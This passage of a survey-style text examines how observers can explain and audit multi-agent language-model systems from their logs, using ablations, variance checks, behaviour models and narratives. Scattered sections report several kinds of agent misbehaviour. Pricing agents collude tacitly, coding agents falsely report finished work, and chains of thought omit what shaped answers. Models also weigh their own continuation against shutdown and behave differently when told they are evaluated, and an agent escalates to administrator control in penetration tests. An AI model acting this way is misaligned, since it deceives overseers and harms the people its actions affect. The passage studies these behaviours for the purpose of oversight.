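Removing an agent often changes what the others do. Without B, A might look up the 2024 figure itself or ask C for it. The success rate of 0.20 would then partly reflect how well A and C do the task without B. It would also depend on whether they know that B is missing. If A's instructions still mention B, A might keep waiting for B's reply.

Removing an agent that directs all the others may stop the system from running at all. Such an agent gets a lot of credit in a removal test, even if any competent model could do its job. Lu and colleagues therefore compared removing an agent with keeping its role but switching the model that runs it.

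Each test can be scored on how evenly it spreads credit among the agents, from 0, where one agent has all of it, to 1, where every agent has an equal share. In groups with a central agent on a Minecraft planning task, removing an agent scored 0.58 and changing its model scored 0.93. Removal mostly shows which roles the system can't run without, while changing the model shows where a different model would make a difference.

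Lu and colleagues also tested a method that takes less compute, in which a language model reads about the system and predicts what would happen without a given agent. This is close to what an observer with access only to the records must do. On the planning task, the predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the real system failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. In groups with a central agent, the models ranked combinations of agents fairly well, but their predicted success rates were less accurate than predicting the average every time.

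The results also depend on which outcome the observer measures, so a claim about an agent's effect needs to name the outcome. In a medical system that Lu and colleagues tested, agents that made diagnoses more accurate sometimes lowered the system's score for ethical behaviour.

### Testing the links between agents

An observer can also leave every agent in place and block one of the links between them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to find out which links a group needs. They block the messages from one agent to another, keep the agents, prompts and other links the same, and run the system again. If Q is the score on the task, the effect of the link is:

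Δ = Q(all links) − Q(all links except this one)

A score can be too coarse to show a difference, especially if it only records pass or fail, so the researchers also run each version five times and measure how much the answers vary in meaning. A link scores higher if blocking it makes the answers less consistent. The researchers keep the highest-scoring links that still give a working system, and train a second model to predict these links for new tasks without rerunning anything.

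Choosing links carefully matters. In an earlier test, Li and colleagues blocked between 5% and 80% of the links at random. Most of these changes made the group less accurate, but a few left its accuracy unchanged or improved it.

The method is better at explaining success than failure. It sets negative effects to zero, so a link that did harm gets the same task score as one that did nothing. If blocking B's link to A led A to look up the right figure, the link would have a large negative effect, which an investigator would want to know. Setting negative effects to zero also makes random variation look useful, because the score counts only chance improvements.

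Consistency can also mislead, since a group that always gives the wrong answer of 3.8% is perfectly consistent. The method also has the same weakness as leave-one-out, because it blocks links one at a time. If two links carry the same information, each can seem unnecessary even though the group needs one of them.

### Questioning a simulator

Reruns are more useful if the observer knows which changes to try. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system that uses a language model to choose the changes and explain the behaviour of vehicles in a driving simulator. A user asks why a vehicle did something. In each query, the model can look up what a vehicle was doing at a given time, add a vehicle, remove one, or test what would have happened if one had acted differently. The simulator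 runs each change, the other vehicles can react to it, and the model uses the results to choose its next query or write an explanation.

For the four-agent log, such a system might first test what would happen if B replied "412", and then test removing D. If the first change fixed the answer and the second made no difference, it could report that the wrong figure affected the answer and that D's approval didn't.

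Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. With every model, AXIS's explanations scored at least 7.7% higher for perceived correctness than explanations written without the simulator. With four of the models, they also improved accuracy by 23% in predicting where a vehicle was heading.

Another language model did the rating and predicting, so the results don't show whether people would find the explanations correct or useful. The simulator also contains the programs that control the vehicles, so an outsider studying language-model agents would need their operator to provide something equivalent. The answers would also vary more from run to run.

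### How much results vary when nothing has changed

Language-model agents can succeed on a task in one run and fail on it in the next. If an observer adds a checking agent and the success rate rises by ten points, the observer needs to know how often the rate rises that much when nothing has changed.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured this while testing whether agents do better if they can learn from each other's failures. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 100 simulated customer-service tasks twice each. After a failed attempt, the system saved the last three tool calls in a shared store. One version of the system ignored the store. Another gave the agent a summary of the saved failures before it started a task, and a third warned the agent when it repeated a saved call.

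The store was empty during the first attempt, so the three versions should have performed equally well. The table shows the differences in their success rates on that attempt, in percentage points, for two random seeds.

| Comparison | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the store minus warnings | +10 | 0 |
| Summary minus warnings | +18 | −3 |

The 18-point difference was statistically significant even after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.012), but it disappeared with the second seed. If the researchers had run only the first seed and hadn't known that the store was empty, they might have concluded that summaries work better than warnings.

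The variation has several sources. The model can respond differently to identical requests, even at the setting meant to make its output most predictable. Another language model plays the customer, and once its first message differs between runs, the rest of the conversation can differ too.

In the comparison that gave a 10-point difference, the two versions had different results on 32 of the 100 tasks. If each of those tasks was equally likely to favour either version, the difference would have a standard deviation of √32, or 5.7 points, so differences of up to about 11 points would be unremarkable. With 1,000 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, that range would shrink to about 3.5 points.

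Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared the differences they saw between equivalent versions with the gains reported for ten recent systems for coordinating agents. Seven of the gains were smaller than those differences. This is a good reason to ask for repeated runs, but it doesn't show that the gains weren't real. The systems used other models and tasks, and a larger test can reliably detect a smaller gain. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy make a similar point, and found that the amount of variation changed when they used a different model or type of task.

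On the second attempt, when the store could have helped, all three versions succeeded on 54% of tasks. But the test had too few tasks to rule out a benefit. The store could only help on tasks that an agent had failed the first time, and each comparison used only the 8 to 17 of those on which the two versions had different results.

They recommend reporting results separately for the cases in which coordination had a chance to help. In the four-agent system, D can help only when there is a mistake to catch. To measure the value of D's check, an observer could take runs in which B had already given a wrong figure and compare those with D to those without it. Including the other runs would make the effect look smaller and make it harder to distinguish from chance.

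Before crediting a gain to coordination, an observer should run the unchanged system at least twice on the same tasks to see how much the results differ. Some effects are too large for variation between runs to plausibly explain. In the shared-store experiment, for example, pairs of gpt-6-astra agents almost always succeeded with the shared store and never without it.

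## What the record shows about instructions and aims

An observer may know that B's reply changed the answer without knowing why A asked B. A's prompt may require it to send every question about 2024 to B, or A may have considered several agents and picked B. The log would contain the same nine events in either case, because it records what A sent but not what led A to send it.

The difference matters for fixing the system and predicting what it will do next. If A is following an instruction to ask B, it will probably keep doing so until somebody changes the prompt, however many mistakes B makes. If A chose B itself, it might switch to another agent once it learns of the mistakes.

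### Two explanations for one log

We call these explanations the fixed workflow and adaptive choice. An observer who has seen similar products might give the fixed workflow a probability of 0.7 and adaptive choice 0.3. To update these probabilities using Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each one by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the nine events are equally likely under both explanations, the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3, however many more logs of the same kind the observer collects.

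Now suppose the operator removes B and runs the system again, and A sends B no message. The observer thinks this had a probability of 0.05 under the fixed workflow and 0.80 under adaptive choice. Then

P(adaptive choice | no message) = (0.3 × 0.80) / (0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.24 / 0.275 = 0.87

If A had messaged the missing agent anyway, the probability of adaptive choice would have fallen to 0.08. The test is useful because either result would have changed the estimate substantially.

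The probability of adaptive choice depends heavily on the 0.05. Some fixed workflows include a rule to skip any unavailable agent. If the observer raised the 0.05 to 0.50 to allow for this, the probability would be only 0.41.

An observer needs replay access to remove B deliberately. An observer who has only the record can look for times when conditions happened to change, such as a day when B was offline or a question in which the user had already supplied the 2024 figure. If A still asked B for the figure the user had supplied, A was probably following a fixed instruction. These cases are weaker evidence than a deliberate test because something else may have changed too. For example, an operator who took B offline may have edited A's prompt on the same day.

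### A sentence in the prompt

The shared-store experiment shows how much one unseen instruction can matter. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent up to 20 steps, and at each step the agent could list the names of the stored entries, read an entry, write one or submit its answer. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34), and its partner had to do the same for 659838 (39). Both had to submit the product of the two sums, 1,326.

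They tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly in 50 runs each. A second researcher rebuilt the system from a written protocol, without access to the original code or results. This researcher first ran the test with prompts of their own, to see whether the behaviour persisted when the wording changed, and then repeated it with the original prompts. The two sides used cryptographic fingerprints to fix their designs and data before they exchanged results. They didn't follow the plan perfectly, because most of the original system's data came from runs made after its author had seen early figures from the new-prompt test. The prompts and settings for those runs had already been fixed, however.

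The table shows the number of valid runs in which at least one agent read an entry that another had written.

| Model | Original system | Rebuilt system, original prompts | Rebuilt system, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| gpt-5.4 | 50 of 50 | Too few valid runs | 2 of 33 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-5-nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
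| claude-haiku-4-5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | No valid runs |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 50 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

With the original prompts, the two systems mostly agree. The last column is harder to interpret because more than the wording changed. The software for that test rejected any reply with text before the command, and claude-haiku-4-5 often wrote such text, so all 50 of its runs were invalid. The four OpenAI models also ran at a lower reasoning setting.

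Two further results support the earlier finding that pairs succeeded only through the shared store. No pair reached the right answer in 1,214 valid runs where no agent read another's entry. The researchers also removed the store for two models. For one of them, gpt-5-nano, successful runs fell from 15 of 49 to 0 of 49 in the original system, and from 8 of 50 to 0 of 50 in the rebuilt one.

The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything down. In the original system, the paired gemini-3.7-flash agents wrote nothing in 100 runs, while the gpt-6-astra agents wrote in every run. When an agent saw a listing with an entry it had not written, it went on to read the entry in 493 of 501 runs. When Abrahamsson and colleagues put the partner's number in the store before the run began, all four models they tested this way, including gemini-3.7-flash, succeeded in at least 48 of 50 runs in the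 original system. An observer who saw only the earlier runs might have concluded that gemini-3.7-flash couldn't use another agent's work or refused to.

The original prompt told agents to keep working through obstacles "and check your workspace again before submitting". In a follow-up, the researchers removed the words about checking again. For gpt-6-astra, the number of runs in which an agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both systems.

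The instruction mattered because the agents had found the store empty when they first looked. In the original system, 99 of 100 gpt-6-astra agents with the instruction looked again after their partner had written something, and none did without it. Agents without the instruction also wrote less, and at least one of the pair wrote in 28 of 50 runs instead of all 50. The effect was smaller for gpt-5.4-mini, which fell from 33 to 11 of 50 runs in the original system and showed no clear change in the rebuilt one, where many runs were invalid.

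Someone with the logs but not the prompts would see that the agents no longer looked at the store a second time, but not why. A new model version, a tighter deadline or a deliberate ban on sharing could all produce the same change, and an ordinary reminder to check one's work would be an unlikely guess.

Observers could also mistake an effect of the prompt for a trait of the model. With the reminder in the prompt, gpt-6-astra's agents read each other's entries in 50 of 50 runs and claude-sonnet-5's in 2 of 50, which looks like a large difference in willingness to cooperate. Without it, each model's agents did so in 1 of 50. The experiment used small groups of identical models on tasks that named the missing number, so these rates may not carry over to other systems, but observers would still face the same problem.

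### What counts as a joint purpose

Even a copy of every prompt wouldn't establish a claim about the agents' purpose, because agents can pursue the same instruction separately and can work together without being told to.

In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that participants in such an activity must respond to one another's intentions and actions, be committed to the joint activity, and be committed to supporting one another in it. Each must also intend that they do it together, through individual plans that fit together, and all of this must be common knowledge among them. In one of his examples, two singers perform a duet, though neither would help if the other stumbled. Their duet is not a shared cooperative activity because they aren't committed to supporting each other, but a recording of a flawless performance would not show this.

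The four-agent log, a similar recording, contains some evidence of responsiveness, since A used the figures from B and C, but no evidence that B was committed to answering the user's question. No agent visibly got into difficulty, so we can't tell whether another would have helped. To look for mutual support, an observer would need logs in which, say, C failed to find its figure, and would check whether B or D helped without being told to.

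The shared-store agents succeeded together, apparently without meeting Bratman's standard. That standard requires common knowledge of a joint plan, so each agent must know that the other exists, but few of them mentioned another party in their reasoning.

It isn't clear that language models have intentions of the kind Bratman describes, so one might object that this standard is unsuitable for them. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers a way around this problem. Taking the stance means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argues that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really has those beliefs and desires, and nothing further has to be found inside it.

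On this view, an observer may say that the four agents aim to answer the user if that assumption predicts what they do, and does so better than a simpler one. The nine events alone are consistent with both this aim and the simpler idea that each agent only answers requests. If C never replied, agents with a joint aim should find the figure some other way, while agents that only answer requests would leave it missing.

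The shared-store results count against a joint aim even by Dennett's standard. If each pair had wanted to solve the problem together, removing a reminder shouldn't have stopped almost all of them from looking for the missing number. We can predict the results better by assuming that each agent follows its instructions and uses whatever it finds in its notes. Bratman and Dennett disagree about what successful prediction proves, but both views give an observer reason to see how the agents behave in unusual conditions.

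Perrault and Wilder give an example of how to choose such conditions. They told each model that it had to earn credits to avoid being shut down, and offered it choices that affected both its own credits and another model's. In one version, the other model would never learn of the choice, while in another, future partners would see it. A model that is generous only to build a reputation should be less generous when nobody will know.

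In the first version, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 both valued credits for a "continuation" of themselves as highly as their own credits. When their choices became public, GPT-5.6 Sol gave more to other models, which suggests that reputation was one of its motives. Claude Fable 5.1 was already generous to nearly everyone and changed little. The two models therefore seem to have made the same generous choice for different reasons.

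GPT-5.6 Sol was also often willing to accept its own shutdown if another model, described as its "continuation", would gain 10,000 credits, but almost never if that model was described as its "fork". The descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder take this as a sign that the model cares more about whatever it regards as close to itself. The result could also show how easily wording sways the model, and they warn that current models' dispositions in this area change dramatically with the framing of the task.

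### Forcing a departure from the pattern

Researchers who study pricing algorithms can test more directly whether agents are keeping to an arrangement. They wait until the agents' behaviour settles, force one agent to depart from it, and watch whether the others respond.

Calvano and colleagues made this test well known in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated two competing firms that set prices using Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. Prices settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for one period, its rival cut its price too, and then both returned to the high price. They interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment that kept prices high.

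Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of such programs and found the same result. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. Cutting the price for one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

They then forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival's price still fell below its starting level in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, which shouldn't have happened if its price cuts were a punishment for undercutting. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same pattern, so prices would have returned to it after any disturbance.

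The threat of retaliation also did not generally make undercutting unprofitable. If its partner's strategy stayed fixed, a firm following the best possible plan of departures would have earned 17.5% more profit on average. Training ended the programs' experimentation before they found such plans. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, the average margin above the competitive level fell from 0.669 to 0.134, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

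Some algorithms may still learn to punish. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a different learning method and found that punishments made one-period departures unprofitable in 36% of simulations. Together, the two papers suggest that whether algorithms learn to punish depends on the algorithm, and that an observer needs to try several kinds of departure before calling a response a punishment.

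*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Neither of the two prompts included an instruction to collude, but both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher with the prompt that stressed avoiding actions that would harm profits than with the one that mentioned exploration and undercutting. When Garra repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second. As in the shared-store experiment, an outsider would see the prices but not the prompt wording that affected them.

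Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to follow a rival's price increases and cuts. That fits reward and punishment, but *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that a seller interested only in its immediate profit would also follow its rival's price. The paper therefore forced one agent to cut its price and measured the other's response. Agents running on Qwen3-32B priced close to the monopoly level, at 0.96 on a similar scale. They responded to a rival's cut with one about half as large, while Q-learning programs responded with one 1.3 times as large. The paper recorded no price wars for the Qwen model.

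Two variations make retaliation an unlikely explanation for the high prices. When the agents' objective covered only the current period, so they had no reason to fear later punishment, the price index was still 0.90. When the researchers multiplied prices by ten, the index fell to 0.25, although a change of units shouldn't affect whether a threat of retaliation works. These results come from one model, and others may behave differently.

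The same kind of test would work on the four-agent system. The observer could make D reply "incorrect" and see whether A reopens the calculation. They should also make D reply with something neutral, such as "received". If A reopens the calculation in both cases, it is reacting to an unexpected reply, so its reaction to "incorrect" doesn't show that it relies on D's judgement.

### Stated plans and actual behaviour

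What agents say they are going to do can be misleading evidence of their purpose, as *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks drawn from open-source software. Each agent had to add one feature, and the two features touched related parts of the code. The agents worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features.

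Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features alone. The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand to find out why. In 42% of them, an agent had been told what its partner was doing and acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the other 26%, an agent failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

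In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 of a file and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had only the messages, which suggested that the agent had kept its promise. An observer who also had the file changes could see that the check was missing, but couldn't tell whether the agent had forgotten it, wrongly believed it had added it, or never meant to add it.

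Plans had some value as evidence. The rate of conflicting edits was 29.4% when an agent sent a plan in the first turn, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents that plan early may also be better at the task in other ways, so the plan itself may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models may do more of what they promise.

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the reason an agent gives for a move in poker, its recorded beliefs about its opponents, and the move itself. The agent must write its reason before it acts. A set of rules and a language model then check the reason against the move and the odds.

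Most reasons passed this check before the shared cards appeared. Afterwards, many more reasons contradicted the move, gave an implausible justification or left out relevant beliefs. A reason that passes is labelled "faithful", but the check measures consistency, so a poor player who honestly explains a bad bet could fail, while a plausible reason made up for a good bet could pass.

The test of beliefs is stronger because Wang and colleagues altered one recorded belief, such as how aggressive an opponent was, and kept the rest of the situation the same. The agent's decision changed in about a quarter of cases, and close to 90% of the changes went in the expected direction. The recorded beliefs therefore had some influence on what agents did. An outsider couldn't run this test, because the beliefs aren't part of an interaction trace.

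Messages may also carry meaning that an observer misses, because agents can use ordinary words in ways that only they understand.

### Would the chain of thought settle it?

Someone with internal access could read each agent's chain of thought, which often helps. If A's reasoning includes "my instructions say to ask B", the fixed-workflow explanation becomes much more likely. Written plans can also affect behaviour. Fish and colleagues took finished pricing runs, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and restarted from that point. The agent then set higher prices.

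Models may omit from their reasoning what influenced their answers. A common test adds a hint to a question, then checks whether the hint changes the model's answer and whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that in tests by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), models disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20% of cases. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason are more faithful than others but still far from perfect.

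Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and that justify each answer. It also reports cases in which the reasoning contained nothing false but omitted an important part of the decision.

Perrault and Wilder provide more recent evidence that bears directly on motives. They knew which changes in conditions had altered each model's choices, so they could check whether its reasoning mentioned the corresponding motive. GLM 5.3's full chain of thought was available, and it usually did mention the motive. But the model also treated partners differently if they spent their spare credits on video games, and when it shared out preferred tasks, its reasoning didn't clearly give this as the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol's developer provides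 only summaries of its reasoning, and several shifts in the model's behaviour were almost entirely absent from them.

A motive's absence from the record is weak evidence that there was none, because models don't write down everything they have been told. In one condition, the prompt stated that the model was in an evaluation. GLM 5.3 mentioned this, or some other sign that the situation was artificial, in 46% of responses, Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 29%, and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did.

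A joint purpose is harder to infer from chains of thought than one agent's motive, because each chain of thought covers a single agent, while Bratman's standard concerns what all of them intend and know about one another. If A wrote that the group was working together for the user, an observer would still need B's, C's and D's reasoning to find out whether they thought so too.

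## Writing the explanation and checking it

Once an observer knows which claims the record supports, they have to present those claims in a form that suits the readers and what those readers want to know.

| Form | Reader it suits | Question it answers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of recurring behaviour | A developer or auditor who studies one system over time | What do the agents usually do next, and where do they get stuck? | Logs of many similar runs |
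| Summary of joint behaviour | An operator who works alongside the agents | Who does what, and in what order? | Logs that show which tasks each agent finished |
| Answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions | An operator with a decision to make | Under what conditions do the agents do this task? | Many runs, often simulated |
| Narrative | A customer, regulator or incident investigator | What happened in this run? | One log |

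An incident report may need two of these, such as a narrative of the failed run and a behaviour model to show whether that run was unusual.

### Modelling recurring behaviour

The simplest behaviour model looks at the last event and counts what came next. Suppose an observer has logs of 200 runs and wants to know how often agents submit an answer right after they receive a reply. They do so in 100 runs, so the model puts the probability at 50%. The picture changes once the observer separates the runs by what happened earlier:

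| Earlier in the run | Runs | Agents submit after the reply | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check took place | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| No check took place | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All runs | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The 50% average is correct but describes neither kind of run, so an auditor who relied on it would miss that these agents rarely submit unchecked work.

Automata learning is a family of methods that look for such differences automatically. It works in four steps:

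1. Replace each event with a short label, so that "421" and "437" both become "reply".
2. Arrange the runs in a tree. Runs that start with the same labels share a branch until they differ, so each point in the tree stands for one history.
3. Merge histories that end in the same label and have similar continuations.
4. Treat each merged group as a state, and use the counts to work out the probability of moving from one state to another.

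In the example, "reply after a check" and "reply without a check" would become separate states. The algorithm Alergia decides whether to merge two histories by comparing how often each possible next event follows them. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs with each history, and the next event follows in f₁ and f₂ of them, Alergia considers the histories compatible when

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

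Alergia then applies the same test to the events that follow. The analyst chooses α, which controls how large a difference must be to count. With α = 0.05 and 100 runs of each history, the limit is 0.27. The observed difference is 0.80, so the states stay separate. With only 10 runs of each, the limit rises to 0.86, so Alergia would merge the two histories and report 50%, and the finished diagram would not show that they had differed.

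In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) apply this method to a language-model agent that tries to gain administrator control of deliberately vulnerable computers. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 machines. A language model proposed categories for the agent's commands and the computer's responses, merged categories that meant the same thing, and labelled every step. Alergia then built one model per machine. Twenty runs is a small number for this purpose, because 20 runs split evenly between two histories would not have revealed the difference in the example above.

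The models show habits that a single log can't. On one machine, the settings let the agent run any command as administrator. After discovering this, the agent took control immediately in 30% of cases and kept exploring in the others. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't explain why the agent kept exploring.

Full models can be too large to read, so the researchers also produced short versions that keep only the routes to success. They reduced one model from 57 states to 7, which made it clear that the agent succeeded by reading the machine's command history. They reduced another from 41 states to 7 by merging loops of exploration, but a reader of the short version could overlook that one of those loops included reading a file that was important to success.

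The researchers also used the learned models to guide a smaller language model. It gained control in 1 of 60 attempts without help, 7 of 60 with a list of the most common successful steps, and 23 of 60 when software tracked its position in the learned model and suggested one step at a time. The learned models therefore contain useful knowledge about the machines, but they may not describe the original agent accurately, because hints can help even if the probabilities behind them are wrong. The paper reports no test of the models' predictions on unseen runs, and it leaves the question of whether people understand the models to future studies.

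ATLAS also models a single agent. In a group, agents often work at the same time, and each possible order of their events would count as a different history. For example, nine sequences fit the four-agent log if its event numbers are lost. The runs would then be spread over many histories, with few examples of each.

### Summaries and answers to questions

A summary can avoid this problem by leaving the order of events open wherever the record doesn't show it. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) does this with Hasse diagrams. Each node is a task, labeled with the agents that completed it, and an arrow means one task came before another. In a diagram of the four-agent log, the look-ups by B and C would sit side by side, and both would lead to A's calculation, followed by D's check and A's submission.

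The agents in this research learned by trial and error in simple simulated worlds, such as a search-and-rescue scene. Each acts on what it can see nearby, and no central program directs them. The software lists each agent's finished tasks in order and joins the lists wherever agents completed a task together.

A user can then ask three kinds of question. For "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?", the software compares many simulated runs and looks for the shortest set of conditions that distinguishes the points where those agents do C from other points. It reports a condition with "must" if the diagrams show it before C, and with "may" if they don't specify the order. For a "why not" question, it compares the user's situation with successful cases and reports what is missing. For a "what" question, it lists the tasks that come next and those that may come next.

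For the four-agent log, the answer to "When does C write its figure?" could be "A must have asked C, and B may need to have replied." The second condition seems unnecessary, because C's look-up doesn't use B's figure, but the order of events alone can't rule it out. The word "must" describes only the runs that the software compared, and the agents might manage without A's request in some other run.

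Too much uncertainty makes the answers unhelpful. In a simulated warehouse with 4 robots and 19 tasks, the method's "when" explanations contained 153 conditions, all of them "may" conditions.

Boggess and colleagues tested both forms on people recruited through university mailing lists. In the first study, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with separate diagrams for each agent. In the second, 21 participants predicted the agents' behaviour significantly better with the new answers than with those from an older method, for all three kinds of question. The older method left out uncertain conditions, so its users lacked some of the information they needed. The result supports stating uncertainty, but it doesn't show that "may" is the best way to state it.

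An interaction trace alone is not enough for the method, which uses the agents' states and rewards to work out which tasks they finished and needs simulated runs to answer questions about conditions. An outsider could still draw a Hasse diagram of one run if the log marks finished tasks.

*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) summarises what a team does over time. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs of each of four tasks, including one in which four tanks fight in the video game StarCraft II. Their software divides the runs into time intervals, combines what the agents typically did in each, keeps only actions that at least two agents shared, and merges repeats. For the tanks, it produced a short plan that we can read as "stay away from the enemy, spread out, advance, then fire together at one enemy after another".

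The researchers tested this plan by making the tanks follow it. The tanks won 93.2% of battles, compared with 93.7% for the original agents. The plan's spreading moves matter for winning, since changing one of them lowered the win rate to 88.1% and removing them lowered it to 19.8%.

The plan may still misdescribe how the original agents decide. They could react to what they saw, while the plan contains the same orders at the same times for every battle. The paper rates this scenario as having little randomness, so a fixed plan can win even if the agents never followed one. Repeating the test in a scenario where starting positions vary would be more informative.

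MEASE needs the agents' actions from many runs. A detailed log could supply these, but testing the plan requires control of the simulator. MEASE also suits teams whose members do similar things. In the four-agent log, each agent has a different job, so MEASE's rule of keeping only shared actions would remove almost everything.

### Narratives tied to the record

Most readers of an incident report want to know what happened in one run. A language model can write a fluent account directly from a log, but it may add events that didn't happen. Vineis and colleagues reduce this risk by building a structured report first.

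The software splits the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled and whether the trace contains evidence for it. It records evidence from the agent separately from evidence returned by tools. Each yes must point to a place in the trace, and ordinary code rejects pointers to the wrong kind of entry. Comparing actions with evidence reveals mismatches, such as an agent that proceeds as if it had found a date when nothing in the trace supplies one. A language model then writes the narrative using only the resulting report.

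The researchers tested this on GAIA, a set of questions that call for tools such as web search, and HotpotQA, a set that requires facts from several articles. They compared it with two simpler methods. In one, a language model filled in the whole report in a single step, and the same narrator wrote it up. In the other, a language model wrote the narrative directly from the trace. All three methods used the same model.

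For 32 traces, a person also built the report by hand. The new method's reports matched 82% of the person's entries on average, while the single-step reports matched 6%. One wrong detail made a whole entry count as wrong, which probably exaggerates how bad the single-step reports were. The new method did worse on the reasoning-heavy TRAIL traces, matching 64%.

Human evaluators rated 97% of narratives from the full method positively overall, compared with 55% of those based on single-step reports and 31% of those written directly from the trace. Direct writing also produced no narrative for 99 of the 548 traces, partly because some traces were too long for the model.

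All the tests covered one agent at a time. Extending the method to groups would mean tracking evidence separately for each agent, because a figure that C has seen may never have reached A. The extended method would also, like the original, deliberately not check whether an answer is right. In the four-agent log, it would count B's "421" as outside evidence for the 2024 figure and A's use of it as well supported.

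### An explanation of the four-agent log

The following explanation takes about 100 words. Each sentence has its events and its kind of claim beside it.

| Explanation | Events | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked A for a percentage change, and A's requests for the two figures reached B and C. | 1–5 | Contact |
| B replied "421", C wrote "437" to a shared file, and A read the file. | 4–6 | Contact |
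| A probably took its figures from B and C, since it sent the same numbers to D. | 4–7 | Dependence |
| D received the calculation and replied "correct", but the log contains no look-up by D. | 7–8 | Contact |
| The true 2024 figure, from an outside source, is 412, so a correct reply from B would probably have changed the answer from 3.8% to 6.1%. | 4, 7, 9 | Effect |
| The log doesn't establish whether the agents shared an aim. | 1–9 | Purpose |

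The third and fifth sentences include "probably" because they rest on one run. The explanation doesn't say that B swapped two digits, because no event shows how B got its figure. It also doesn't say that D's approval led A to submit, because the log doesn't record A receiving it.

### Checking the explanation

Someone other than the author should look up the events behind each sentence and check whether they support it. This reviewer should also read the log for events that the explanation omits. An account of the four-agent log that omitted D would pass the first of these checks, but it would leave out that the agents' own process included a check.

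The observer can also test whether an explanation depends on the record by editing a copy of the log. If the observer deletes event 6, an analyst writing a new explanation from that copy should no longer state that A read the file, and should be less certain that 437 came from C. An analyst who still writes the same explanation has filled in the missing event by assuming what usually happens.

An explanation of recurring behaviour should also predict runs that the analyst hasn't seen. One way to score predictions is to take the difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), square it, and average over the runs, so lower scores are better. In the earlier example, the model that always predicts a 50% chance of submission scores 0.25, while the model that takes checks into account scores 0.09. The analyst has to set the test runs aside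 before choosing labels for events, since choosing them after seeing those runs could make the predictions look better than they are.

A rival explanation may fit the record just as well. For instance, if A and B had both relied on the misprinted table considered earlier, that would also explain all nine events. If the observer can't tell which explanation is right because there are no logs in which B gives a different figure, the report should mention the rival. It helps to have a second person develop the rival, because the author of the first explanation has little reason to make it strong.

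An observer can also work with the operator to test the analyst on logs with known answers. The operator could make B give a wrong figure in 20 of 40 runs and ask the analyst which runs contain the error. The other 20 runs are just as important, because an analyst who blamed B every time would find all the planted errors. As with failure attribution, a good score on planted errors doesn't guarantee good performance on a real incident.

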